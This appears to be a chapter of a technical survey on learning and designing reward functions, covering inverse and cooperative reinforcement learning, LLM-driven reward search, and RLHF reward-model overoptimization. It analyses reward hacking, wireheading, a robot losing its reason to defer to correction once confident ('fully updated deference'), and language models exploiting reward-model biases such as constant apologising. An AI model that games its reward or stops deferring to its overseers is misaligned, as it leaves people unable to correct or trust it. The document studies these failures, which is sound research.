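The commuter's preference for path A came out as 1 only because the model assumed a particular degree of rationality. A more general version says that a person's choices follow exp(β × return), where β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. At β = 0 the choices are random, and at a very large β they are nearly always right. The 73% and 27% then show only that

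β × (return of A − return of B) = 1.

Three different descriptions fit a person who takes path A on 73% of mornings: they have β = 1 and think A is better by 1, they are more reliable, with β = 2, and think A is better by 0.5, or they have β = −1, think B is better by 1, and tend to choose the option they think is worse. Watching for longer would not show which description is right, because all three predict the same 73%.

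Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show how general this problem is. They describe a person as a pair made up of a reward function and a planner, which is whatever process turns the reward into behaviour, including every bias and mistake. The walk through the corridor has at least these explanations:

| Planner | Reward |
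|---|---|
| Maximises the return | 1 for reaching the goal |
| Minimises the return | −1 for reaching the goal |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for every step right |
| Steps right whatever the reward is | 0 |

Any reward function fits any behaviour if nothing is assumed about the planner, the process that turns a reward into behaviour, because some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward. A machine that assumes nothing about planners therefore can't rule out that it is pursuing the wrong goal. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a proof that, whatever policy the machine follows, its loss under some possible reward is at least half the worst possible loss.

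When explanations fit equally well, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward together. Adding two minus signs turns a program for "maximises R" into one for "minimises −R", so simplicity hardly distinguishes what a person wants from the exact opposite. The explanations in the last two rows of the table are simpler still, because their shortest programs are barely longer than a program for the behaviour itself, which any explanation has to reproduce.

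The true explanation is probably longer, because it has to specify the person's biases in detail. In one experiment, people's willingness to pay for goods shifted with the last digits of their social security numbers, and the effect was stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of the planner would have to include such facts. This part of the argument is a conjecture. The measure of simplicity depends on the programming language, but the result about opposites holds in any language where adding a minus sign is easy.

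Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a machine needs some normative assumptions about what counts as reasonable behaviour, which it cannot learn from observation alone. People evidently share many of these assumptions, since they often agree about what somebody else wants and when that person is being foolish. One might be that people usually choose correctly when a choice is easy, which would exclude the perverse commuter. Asking people what they want also requires an assumption, because speaking is behaviour too, and a perverse speaker would say the opposite of what they want.

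### What more data can settle

Some ambiguity about the reward is harmless. Doubling every reward, for example, leaves the best policy unchanged. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) give an exact test for when ambiguity matters. If all the reward functions that would produce the same data also lead to the same answer to the designer's question, such as which policy is best, the designer doesn't need to know which of them is the true one.

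Rewards that lead to the same behaviour in one environment can lead to different behaviour in another. Suppose a step leads to a red room or a blue room with equal chances. A reward of 1 for either room and a reward of 0 for red and 2 for blue both average 1, so they lead to the same behaviour. If the chance of red later rises to nine in ten, the averages become 1 and 0.2, and the best policy may differ. A learned reward may therefore fail to carry over to a new environment, because behaviour in the original one could not show which of the two rewards was correct.

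The kind of data also matters. A driver skilled enough that the risk of a crash is practically zero would drive the same way whether the penalty for a crash was 10 or 100,000. Demonstrations by that driver therefore can't reveal the size of the penalty, which many of the driving papers got wrong, but the driver's choices between risky trips could. Skalse and colleagues' framework compares data sources by which reward functions each can distinguish, and two sources together can distinguish more than either can alone.

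Changing the task also helps identify the reward. If choices follow the exponential rule with a known β, demonstrations of the same reward under two different discount factors can determine it up to a constant. For example, the corridor's potential-based shaping bonus cancels on a trip from cell 0 to cell 1 and back when γ is 0.9, so a person with that discount factor would behave the same with or without it. A person with γ at 0.99 would lose 0.045 from the bonus on the same trip, which would affect how often they made the trip.

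All of this assumes that the model of the person is correct. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, stress that the relationship between people's preferences and their behaviour is very complex. A wrong discount factor alone can lead a program to infer the wrong reward. Suppose someone whose impulsive choices discount the future by half at each step chooses a treat worth 1 now over a health benefit three steps later. The choice shows that the benefit is worth less than 8, since 8 × 0.5³ = 1. A program that assumes a discount factor of 0.9 concludes that it is worth less than about 1.4. If the person values the benefit at 5, the program will undervalue it and buy far too many treats.

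More demonstrations would only reinforce that program's mistake. Exponential choice models random slips well, but Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people's errors are often systematic, and the same mistake repeated many times looks like a preference. They also describe an early attempt at a compromise, in which a flexible model of the planner starts close to exponential choice and then adapts to a person's consistent biases.

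### A written reward as evidence

A person can also reveal a goal by writing a reward function. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposes that a robot should treat the function as evidence about what the designer wants rather than as the definition of it.

In one example, an engineer called Alice builds a robot that should reach a target quickly and avoid grass where it can. She tests her reward function on maps with grass and dirt paths, and the robot behaves well. It then encounters lava, which Alice never thought about. Her reward function gives lava an arbitrary value, so the robot may drive straight into it to maximise its reward.

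Inverse reward design assumes that designers tend to write reward functions that lead to good behaviour in the environments they had in mind. In symbols, the probability that Alice writes a function w̃ when her true reward is w* is

P(w̃ | w*) ∝ exp(β × expected true return in the training environment),

where the expected return is that of a robot trained on w̃, and β measures how good she is at designing rewards. The robot inverts this with Bayes' rule to get a probability for each possible true reward. On maps without lava, a true reward that penalises lava would have led to the same good behaviour as one that ignores it. Alice's function therefore tells the robot a lot about grass and nothing about lava.

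Many participants in the Hungry Thirsty study wrote reward functions that worked only in the easier layouts. If a robot had a record of which layouts a participant had tried, it could treat the reward function as less reliable in the others.

A robot that is uncertain about the reward for lava may still cross it. Suppose it considers values of −10, 0 and 10 for a square of lava equally likely. The average is zero, so a robot that maximises its expected return treats lava as harmless and takes any short cut across it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead have the robot plan for the worst value it considers possible, here −10. It then takes the detour unless the extra steps would lose it more than 10 units of reward.

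They tested this on simulated maps. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and 5% of each test map was lava. In the easier tests, where the robot had a feature for each kind of terrain, it avoided lava far more reliably than a robot that took the reward literally. It also coped with a form of reward hacking, in which a new kind of square looked like the target to one sensor and like grass to the other. The sensors had always agreed in training, so the robot did not rely on either alone and went to a target that both recognised.

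In a harder test, the robot had no feature for lava, only 50 numbers describing each square. It still mostly avoided lava when Alice's reward was a direct function of those numbers. When her reward depended on a classifier that sorted every square into dirt, grass or target, all the methods did much worse, because the classifier could label lava as a target before the robot could take uncertainty into account.

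A robot this cautious avoids unfamiliar lava, but it also avoids an unfamiliar pot of gold. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggest that it should ask the designer when it meets something unfamiliar. Their method also has to solve a planning problem for each reward function it considers, and it considers only reward functions that are weighted sums of features. They tested it only with simulated designers. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) builds on the method to make the designer's job easier. The designer writes a separate reward function for each environment, without considering the others, and the program combines them into one that is consistent with them all.

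### Teaching on purpose

In standard inverse reinforcement learning, a robot watches a person who acts as if the robot were not there. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, identify two problems with this. The first is that a robot that watches someone make coffee and adopts that person's reward will want coffee for itself. The second is that doing a task efficiently is often a poor way to teach it. A good teacher would show the robot where the spare coffee is and what to do about a pot left on the hotplate, even though neither helps to make the current cup.

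Cooperative IRL describes the situation as a two-player game between a person and a robot. Both receive the same reward, which depends on a parameter θ that only the person knows. The robot therefore does well only by giving the person what they want, so it has a reason to find out what that is, and the person has a reason to teach it.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate the game with office supplies. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple is worth 1 − θ, where θ is between 0 and 1. The robot at first considers every value of θ equally likely. The person goes first and can make two paperclips, two staples or one of each. The robot watches and can then make 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each.

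Suppose θ is 0.49, so the person slightly prefers staples. If the person ignores the robot, they make two staples, worth 1.02. The robot infers that θ is somewhere below 0.5 and makes 90 staples, worth 45.9. If the person instead makes one of each item, worth 1 in total, the robot infers that θ is near 0.5 and makes 50 of each, worth 50. The person's own items are then worth 0.02 less, but the robot's are worth 4.1 more.

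The same calculation shows when teaching is worthwhile. Making two staples, followed by 90 more, is worth 92(1 − θ), and making one of each, followed by 50 of both, is worth 51. Making one of each is therefore better than making two staples when θ is above 41/92 (about 0.45). By symmetry, θ must also be below 51/92 (about 0.55) for one of each to be the best choice. An expert who ignored the robot would make one of each only when θ was exactly 0.5.

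In a simulated navigation task with 500 randomly chosen rewards, robots learned much better from demonstrations designed to teach than from expert demonstrations. An expert went directly to the best spot and stayed there, while a teacher also visited the second-best spot, so the robot learned about both. The robot learned best when it assumed the person was fairly but not perfectly rational. It learned nothing if it assumed the person chose at random, and if it assumed perfect choices, too many rewards predicted the same path for it to tell them apart.

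Even waiting can convey information in such a game. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes a person and a robot who cook together. The person wants a dish other than soup, but no ingredient she could pick would make this clear, so she waits. The robot infers that she would have picked tomatoes if she had wanted soup, and responds correctly.

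These inferences work because each player knows how the other will reason. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can program a real person to follow the agreed strategy. If she waits because she is answering the phone, the robot will wrongly infer that she is sending it a message. The 2018 paper offers a faster way to solve the game but says that value alignment in the complicated real world is still far off.

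### Byrnes's five doubts

Byrnes includes IRL and cooperative IRL among the ideas that a field of reward function design should study. But when a reader asked how they relate to his own work, he said he doesn't currently think they are a step forward on the problems that worry him most, which concern very capable agents that learn throughout their lives. He called this a hot take that he was not fully confident in, and gave five partly overlapping reasons.

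A capable agent will learn its own model of the world, made of millions of unlabelled numbers. To infer what a person wants, it has to know which of those numbers represent a person. Cooperative IRL assumes this problem is solved, since the definition of the game specifies which player is the human and what that player's actions are. Proponents have a partial answer in the experiment with unlabelled lava, where the robot avoided something for which it had no concept. But avoiding the unfamiliar is easier than serving a particular person. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also say that their method can't be expected to work unless something close to the true reward is among the candidates.

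**Wireheading.** An agent wireheads when it takes control of the source of its reward instead of doing what the reward stands for. Cooperative IRL handles this better than most designs because the robot's reward depends on what the person really wants, θ, which is fixed before the game begins, so tampering with a sensor gains the robot nothing. In a working machine, however, code has to estimate θ from observations, and an agent that learned to value a high estimate would have a reason to interfere with that code. As a safeguard, Armstrong and Mindermann suggest using the model of the person to detect when a machine is pushing people into situations where they act against their own interests.

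**Fully updated deference.** A robot that is unsure what a person wants has a reason to let the person stop it. Suppose an action is equally likely to be worth 10 or −10, and the person will block it if the robot asks first and the action is harmful. Acting without asking is worth 0 on average, and asking is worth 5. If the robot becomes 99% sure that the action is good, acting is worth 9.8 and asking 9.9, so acting is better if asking has a drawback worth more than 0.1. Once the robot has learned all it expects to learn from people, it no longer has a reason to defer to them.

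A robot that had converged to the right purpose would not need correcting, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues hope to design machines that provably do so. But a robot can also become certain of something false, as the program that misjudged the value of health would have done. The reply to this doubt therefore depends on how accurate the robot's model of human behaviour is.

Byrnes, who works on the safety of AI that learns the way he thinks the brain does, guesses that such an AI would not be compatible with IRL. He worries that the algorithms that are compatible would be much less powerful. Solving the cooperative game exactly does take a lot of computation, even in a small kitchen. But learning a reward from people can work at scale, since developers already train large language models on reward models learned from people's comparisons of answers. Those systems learn the reward first and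 then maximise it, whereas a cooperative robot would keep reasoning about what the person wants.

Byrnes also doubts that a machine that learns what one person wants at this moment, and then wants the same thing, would be real progress against the risks of superintelligent AI. Proponents can fairly answer that cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) was designed to avoid part of this problem, because the robot aims to satisfy a person who wants coffee and does not come to want coffee itself. Its definition also allows θ, the parameter that describes what the person wants, to represent lasting values as well as passing wishes. But the game has only one person, whose θ never changes, while real people disagree with one another and revise their goals. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that even the order of questions can change what people say they value.

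## Searching for reward functions automatically

A designer who can score a finished agent can leave much of the trial and error to a computer. The computer generates candidate reward functions, trains an agent on each, and keeps the candidate whose agent scores best. *Where Do Rewards Come From?* (Singh, Lewis and Barto, 2009) defined this search precisely. Since 2023, language models that write code have made the search practical for complicated simulated robots.

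### The optimal reward problem

A reward function normally does two jobs. It guides the agent's learning, and it states what the designer wants. Singh and colleagues gave the second job to a separate fitness function, F, which scores the agent's whole history. The agent itself learns only from the reward. The optimal reward function is the one that maximises

E[F(h)],

where h is the history of a given agent as it learns from that reward in an environment drawn at random from a given set. The answer therefore depends on the agent and its environments as well as on the goal.

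The researchers tested the idea in Hungry Thirsty, the food-and-water gridworld that Booth and colleagues later used to study human designers. Each agent lived for 75,000 steps, and its fitness rose by 1 for every step on which it was not hungry. Thirst did not count. The researchers tried 3,240 reward functions, each made up of four numbers between −1 and 1, and this one did best:

| State | Fitness | Best reward |
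|---|---|---|
| Hungry and thirsty | 0 | −0.05 |
| Hungry only | 0 | −0.01 |
| Thirsty only | 1 | 1.0 |
| Neither | 1 | 0.5 |

A hungry agent loses 0.04 less reward per step if it has had a drink. The effect of a drink lasts ten steps on average, so it saves the agent about 0.4, slightly less than the 0.5 it gets for one step of eating. This gives the agent a reason to drink but not to stay at the water. The values for the two states without hunger seem to be in the wrong order, but the agent is so rarely in either state that the researchers left them out of their analysis of thirst.

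Some reward functions with a thirst term beat the best one without it. All of these penalised thirst in hungry agents, and fitness peaked at a penalty of 0.04. With much larger penalties, agents avoided thirst but ate too rarely. Many of Booth and colleagues' participants made a similar mistake. One gave a reward of 0.3 per step for being hungry but not thirsty, which failed when getting food took a 28-step trip. For the same trip, the reward in the table gives about −0.09 + 5 − 0.45 = 4.46, while standing at the water gives at most −0.28.

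The fitness function did very poorly when the researchers used it directly as the reward. They suggest this is because it is never negative. A small penalty per step would make the agent's starting estimates of about zero too high, which encourages exploration. The algorithms in Booth and colleagues' study could learn from the same reward, so the failure depends on the details of the learner.

In a second experiment, agents learned a behaviour that resembled play. Food was kept in closed boxes and escaped unless the agent ate it immediately after opening one. In one version, no food appeared for the first 10,000 of the agent's 20,000 steps. The best of about 54,000 reward functions penalised a hungry agent slightly less when a box was half-open (−0.01) than when none was (−0.05). Agents with this reward function practised opening boxes before any food appeared, so they were ready to get the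 food when it did.

### Why a limited agent can do better with a different reward

With unlimited experience, an agent in Hungry Thirsty could learn from the fitness function alone that drinking leads to eating. But the value of eating has to pass back step by step from the food to the water, and the agent has only one short life. A thirst penalty gives the agent useful feedback as soon as it drinks.

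Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, varied the agent's limits to see when a different reward helps. Their agent is a simulated bird in a small grid with three corridors. There is always one worm, at the end of a corridor, and when the bird eats it another appears at the end of a different one. The designer wants the bird to eat as many worms as possible, but the bird plans only d steps ahead, so a more distant worm does not affect its choices. The researchers therefore added a second reward,

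1 − 1/c,

where c is the number of steps since the bird last took the same action in the same place. It is 0 for an immediate repeat and 0.9 after ten steps, so it favours a systematic search over a random one.

The extra reward helped a lot when the planning depth d was between 0 and 8, and at some depths it helped at least as much as two more steps of planning. It doesn't help when d is 0, because the bird then moves at random whatever its reward, or when d is 8, because the bird can then plan a route to any worm.

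In another experiment, the bird could plan any number of steps ahead but could see a worm only when it was on the same square. When rewarded only for eating worms, it ate fewer than one per 100,000 steps, while a bird moving at random ate one about every 167 steps. With the best mix of the two rewards, it ate one about every 13 steps, compared with about every 9 for an ideal bird that kept track of where it had already looked. The best mix gave a weight of 0.989 to searching and 0.147 to eating, so most of the reward was for something the designer did not want for its own sake.

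Potential-based shaping leaves the best policy unchanged. The optimal reward problem drops that requirement, because a limited agent may never reach the best policy. But the resulting reward compensates for a particular agent's weaknesses, and can be a drawback if they change. If the bird's eyesight improved, the reward might keep it visiting the corridors when it could walk straight to the worm.

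### The search loop

Singh and colleagues tried every candidate on their list, which is feasible only for very simple reward functions. With nine possible values for each of 20 terms, there would be more than 10¹⁹ candidates. Later methods try a few, learn from the results and try again:

1. Propose a batch of candidate reward functions.
2. Discard any that do not run, and perhaps any that rank known failures above known successes.
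3. Train an agent on each remaining candidate.
4. Score each agent's behaviour with a separate measure of success.
5. Keep the best candidates, revise them in the light of the results, and repeat until the budget runs out.

Step 4 needs a separate measure because an agent's return under its own reward function says nothing about other reward functions. Otherwise a candidate that gave a million points for every step would always win. In current notation, the search looks for

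R* ∈ arg max E[F(A(R))],

where A(R) is the policy that learning algorithm A produces from reward function R, and F is the score for that policy. Step 3 usually dominates the cost, since every candidate needs its own training run.

Evolutionary search, an early method, keeps a population of reward functions, makes new ones by altering one or combining parts of two, and retains those whose agents do well. According to the historical review in *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), researchers were evolving reward programs by 2010, but free-form programs took many training runs to improve. Methods that tuned the weights of a fixed list of terms were more practical but could not add new terms. Sorg, Lewis and Singh (2010), in *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent*, avoided separate training runs by adjusting the reward gradually during a single agent's life.

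### Eureka

A language model can propose changes to a program that make sense for the task, whereas random changes are mostly useless. *Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) gave GPT-4 a short description of a task and the simulator's source code, with any existing reward removed. GPT-4 wrote 16 reward functions, and the system trained an agent on each. The system then gave GPT-4 the best reward function and a summary of how the value of each term had changed during training, and GPT-4 wrote 16 more. Each run had five rounds and each task had five runs, so the system trained up to 400 agents per task.

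The summary matters because a single score does not show what went wrong. If one term stays flat throughout training, for example, the agent is not learning from it. Without these summaries, average scores on one group of tasks fell by 28.6%. Revision also did better than writing more first drafts, with two rounds of 16 beating a single round of 32.

Ma and colleagues tested Eureka on 29 simulated tasks with ten kinds of robot, and compared its rewards with those the tasks' designers had written. Eureka did at least as well on 24 tasks (83%), and its average normalised improvement was 52%. A simulated hand also learned to spin a pen after the researchers first trained it to turn the pen to random positions. Starting from a human-written reward improved the results further on the tasks where they tried it. Ma and colleagues suggest that people are good at knowing which quantities matter but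 worse at combining them, which fits the trouble experts had with four numbers in Hungry Thirsty.

A published example for a hand that rotates an object shows what kind of code the search keeps. The first version added the distance between the fingertips and the object to the reward, so the hand earned more by staying away. A revision replaced this with exp(−10 × distance), which is highest at contact. It also added a penalty for spinning the object faster than 0.5, in the simulator's units:

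0.2 × exp(−5 × (speed − 0.5)).

This penalty is about 0.12 at a speed of 0.6 and about 0.001 at 1.5, so it almost disappears when the object spins fast. A human reviewer would probably call that a bug. The search tests only how well the trained agent scores, so it can keep a term that makes little sense.

### Tree search and video judges

*RF-Agent* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) changes how Eureka's search chooses which reward function to revise. Eureka builds only on the winner of the latest round, so it can get stuck. RF-Agent keeps every reward function in a tree, with each revision as a branch of the one it came from. It chooses which branch to extend by score, with a bonus for rarely tried branches. The language model may then change the terms or weights, borrow from other successful reward functions, or try something deliberately different.

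Lee, Subramanian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning*, change the judge. They define the reward design problem in terms of an instruction I, an environment E, a learning algorithm L and a score function S, and look for

R* ∈ arg max S(L(E, R), I).

The score now measures how well the behaviour follows an instruction, which can include how to do the task as well as what to achieve. A vision-language model, which handles both images and text, estimates this score. It splits the instruction into subtasks, analyses videos of each agent, and rates every subtask from 0 to 1 with a reason.

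For example, a humanoid robot had to push a package with both hands but leaned on it with its torso. In response to the weak hand contact, the model rewrote the reward so that moving the package counted in proportion to the weaker hand's contact. If one hand's contact is 1 and the other's is 0.1, the robot now gets only a tenth of the reward for movement, even though the average contact is 0.55.

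The systems differ in cost as well as method:

| System | What each new reward builds on | Judge during the search | Agents trained per search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eureka, by Ma and colleagues | The best reward of the last round | Task score | Up to 80, repeated five times |
| RF-Agent, by Gao and colleagues | Any promising reward in the tree | Task score and a language model's rating | 80 or 512 |
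| Reward Design Agent, by Lee and colleagues | The best reward of the last round | Vision-language model | 20 or 40 |

Gao and colleagues tested RF-Agent on 17 tasks. They scored seven of them on a scale where 0 is the result of training on the task score and 1 is the result of training on a human-written reward. With GPT-4o writing the reward functions, RF-Agent averaged 2.68, Eureka 2.00 and an evolutionary method called REvolve 2.03. Much of each average comes from a single task, opening a cabinet, where training on the human-written reward worked barely better than training on the task score, so small gains produce large scores on this scale. Without that task, the averages are about 1.34, 1.19 and 1.11, which leaves RF-Agent with a smaller lead and puts all three methods much closer to the human score of 1. RF-Agent also did well on the other ten tasks, which were harder and two-handed,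 and for which every automatic method had a budget of 512 reward functions.

Lee and colleagues report both success and alignment, which is how closely the behaviour followed the instruction, for the Reward Design Agent. On 12 tabletop tasks, the agent scored 0.95 for alignment and Eureka scored 0.87. On four humanoid tasks, the agent scored 0.70 for alignment, Eureka 0.47 and human-written rewards 0.25, although Eureka's success rate was slightly higher than the agent's. Eureka's humanoid delivered a package by throwing it, and Eureka's numerical feedback did not distinguish throwing from pushing.

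*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* compares six such methods on 21 tasks under equal conditions. Claude Opus 5 wrote every reward, and each search trained 40 agents, except for one method that trained far fewer. REvolve had the best results in three of the four groups of tasks. No other method consistently beat the rest, so the comparison did not clearly reproduce RF-Agent's lead over Eureka. The researchers also switched 30 features of these methods on and off, and only four clearly helped. One was keeping the version of the agent that earned the most reward during training instead of the final version.

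Researchers started from the Reward Design Agent, tried 24 variants on four tasks, and combined the simple changes that worked. Two versions of the combined method took first and second place overall, even when the tasks used to develop them were excluded. The comparison covers only simulated robots, but it suggests that much of the reported progress came from differences in models, budgets and test tasks.

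### The measure of success has to come from somewhere

All these searches need a way to tell success from failure before they start. Eureka and RF-Agent use the benchmark's existing rule for scoring each task. Such a rule is easy to write for tasks like turning a pen or opening a door. But if the rule is wrong, a better search will find rewards that exploit the mistake more effectively.

In the 2026 comparison, two of the researchers watched videos of trained agents and rated how naturally they moved. Nine of 67 agents trained to walk or crawl reached at least 75% of the benchmark's own reward, and the raters judged all nine unnatural. The researchers also hand-wrote simple programs that hopped backwards or rocked in place, and these scored about as well. In a simulated care task, a robot that scored well for scratching a patient's itch pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3,000 newtons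 at one point, roughly the weight of 300 kilograms.

A model that watches videos can notice that a package was thrown, but force is hard to see on video. In the same study, human ratings of whether an agent had done its task correlated with the benchmark score at 0.78 for simple arm tasks, 0.36 for care tasks and 0.26 for humanoids. If people cannot judge a task from video, a vision-language model probably cannot either. Lee and colleagues' alignment scores also come from a vision-language model, so both the search and the evaluation could miss a fault that such models tend to overlook.

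Ma and colleagues acknowledge that a task score may not fully match what people want, or may not exist. In such cases, people can judge the agent's behaviour themselves. In one test, a person replaced the automatic summaries with written comments on how a humanoid ran. The resulting agent was slightly slower but steadier, and a large majority of 20 people preferred it to the agent with the best score.

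*ENPIRE* (Xiao, Xie and colleagues, 2026) takes a similar approach with real robots. People provide a few minutes of recorded successes and failures, and a coding agent writes a program that tells them apart. For threading a zip tie, the program checks two camera views, because a miss can look like a success from a single view. The coding agents then improve the robot's policy without further help, but they cannot alter this program. The recordings replace a hand-written rule, but people still decide what counts as success, and the program may misjudge situations the recordings do not cover.

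### Rewards that suit one learner

The optimal reward problem is to find the best reward for a particular agent, so the solution need not suit a different one. When Booth and colleagues changed the discount factor, the learning rate or the algorithm, the ranking of reward functions changed almost completely. An automatic search chooses from dozens or hundreds of candidates, usually with a single algorithm, so it can easily overfit.

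Ma and colleagues recognise that the same reward can work well with one algorithm and badly with another, which is one reason they give GPT-4 detailed training records. But they test the finished rewards with the same algorithm and settings that the search used, as do Gao and colleagues. Both teams retrain agents several times on the final reward, which guards against being misled by one lucky run but does not show whether the reward would work with a different algorithm or settings.

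*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* also measures how much each winning reward differs from the benchmark's own, ignoring differences due only to potential-based shaping. On ten arm tasks, the difference grew slightly over five rounds, even as the agents improved. Across tasks, rewards closer to the benchmark's did not produce better agents. A reward found by search is therefore better understood as a training aid than as an improved statement of the goal.

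Overfitting may be less of a danger for strong learners on easy tasks. The comparison used a modest algorithm for its arm tasks because a stronger one solved several of them with almost any reasonable reward. On harder tasks, a designer who plans to switch algorithms can train a few agents on the finished reward with the new algorithm and score them by the original measure of success. This takes a handful of training runs, compared with the 20 to 512 used in the search.

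## Choosing rewards for language models

An automatic search needs a measure of success before it starts, and most tasks people give a language model have no such measure. No simple program can score the quality of a summary or check whether advice about a persistent cough is sound. Developers still use reinforcement learning for these tasks, so they have to build a source of reward.

*Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) describes text generation as a reinforcement learning problem. The state is the prompt plus everything the model has written so far, the action is the next token, and the policy is the language model. The reward can come from a model trained on comparisons between answers, a program that checks the answer, or a model that grades the answer against a written list of criteria. The designer also has to decide whether to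 reward the steps of an answer or only its result.

### Learning a reward from comparisons

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) spares the designer from writing a reward function. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the usual procedure:

1. Train a language model to imitate example answers.
2. Sample pairs of answers from it and ask people which answer in each pair is better.
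3. Fit a reward model to their choices. This is typically another language model with an added output that gives a single number.
4. Train the language model to earn a high score from the reward model.

The third step needs a rule that connects scores to choices. The standard one, which Bradley and Terry published in 1952, is

P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)),

where r_A and r_B are the rewards for the two answers. A gap of 0 predicts an even split, a gap of 1 predicts that people choose A 73% of the time, and a gap of 2 predicts 88%. This is the same exponential rule that explained the commuter's choice of route. Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023), in *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, remark that papers on RLHF seldom mention inverse reinforcement learning, although the two are closely related.

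Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. The loss for each comparison is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual choice. If someone chose A over B, the loss is 0.31 if the model scored A one point higher than B, and 1.31 if it scored A one point lower.

A single score hides disagreement among the people whose preferences it represents. If 73% of them choose A, the reward model learns to score A 1 point higher than the alternative, whether everyone slightly prefers A or about a quarter of them strongly object to it. Lambert and colleagues also noted in 2023 that developers had rarely released their reward models or evaluated them rigorously, although these models determine which values the training encourages.

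Developers use comparisons between answers for qualities such as helpfulness and tone, which people can recognise but not easily define. The main drawback is the human labour required. An AI judge can make the comparisons more cheaply, but Pan and colleagues cite evidence that such judges favour their own writing and are influenced by the order of the answers.

The language model can exploit any bias that the reward model has learned from the judges. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) reports that people tend to prefer long answers and that reward models learn this bias. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a case in which a reward model had accidentally learned to give high scores to apologies. The language model kept apologising, and training collapsed.

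### The penalty for drifting

A reward model learns from answers the language model wrote before reinforcement learning. As training changes the language model, its answers differ more and more from those, and the reward model's scores become less reliable. More comparisons of the old answers may not solve this. According to *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling*, standard RLHF can miss the best policy even with unlimited data.

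Developers therefore usually subtract a penalty for drifting away from the starting model. In the form that Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) give in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, training maximises

E[r] − β KL(π ‖ π₀),

where π is the model in training, π₀ is the starting model and β sets the strength of the penalty. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log[π(y)/π₀(y)] over the answers y that the new model gives. It is zero when the two models give every answer with the same probability, and it grows as the new model favours answers that the old one rarely gave.

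Suppose the starting model apologises in 10% of its answers, and the reward model gives 2 to an apology and 0 to anything else. Without a penalty, the best policy is to apologise every time. With a penalty weight β of 1, that policy scores 2 − ln 10, or about −0.30, while leaving the model unchanged scores 0.20. The best policy apologises in 45% of answers and scores 0.49. If β is 0.5, the best policy apologises in 86% of answers.

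The penalty reduces the damage from a faulty reward model but does not correct the model's faults. It also holds back real improvements, because it depends on how unusual an answer is for the starting model, not on whether the answer is good.

### How far a reward model can guide training

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens when a language model optimises an imperfect reward model for too long. Because human judgements would have cost too much, they used a reward model with six billion parameters instead. They used its "gold" scores to label 100,000 comparisons between answers, trained smaller reward models on these comparisons, and then optimised a language model against each one. The gold score rose at first and later fell, even as the smaller model's score kept rising.

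One of their methods, best-of-n sampling, generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest score. The gold score of that answer closely followed the formula

d(a − bd),

where d is the square root of the KL divergence, and a and b are constants for each reward model. Suppose a is 1 and b is 0.2. The gold score then peaks at 1.25 when d is 2.5, which corresponds to choosing from about 1,400 answers. Choosing from 60,000 lowers it to about 1.16, so more than 40 times as much sampling gives a worse answer. The researchers proposed the formula after testing up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. Reinforcement learning followed a similar curve but drifted much further for the same gain.

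The reward models must have made larger or more systematic errors on the answers that training favoured, because simple noise would not have made the gold score fall. If a reward model's score were true quality plus independent noise, both following bell curves of equal width, half of every apparent gain would be real. The gold score would then rise more slowly than the reward model's score, but it would never fall.

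Larger reward models and more comparisons helped, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. The drift penalty did not improve the gold score at any given distance from the starting model. It worked like stopping training early, though Gao, Schulman and Hilton warn that this result may depend on their settings.

Some later methods train the language model directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) shows that these methods also over-optimise, following the same kind of curve, when GPT-4 judges the answers. Correcting for length did not solve the problem.

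Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how much drift a given number of comparisons can support. In a simplified model of the problem, they proved that the average gain in true quality cannot exceed

σ√(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where K is the permitted KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons, σ is the spread in quality between answers, and p is the chance that any given answer is relevant to a new prompt. If p is 0.01 and K is large, 10,000 comparisons allow a gain of at most 3.3σ, and a million allow 4.5σ. A hundred times as much data therefore raises the limit by only 37%. Drift beyond the logarithmic term, which is 5.3 in the smaller case and 9.9 in the larger, cannot raise the limit at all.

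Their experiments used up to 300,000 comparisons, and the predicted pattern fitted the results closely. But a 70-billion-parameter model supplied the scores treated as true, so this study, like the 2022 one, measures how far one model departs from another. People may disagree with a reward model in ways that neither study measured.

### Checking answers automatically

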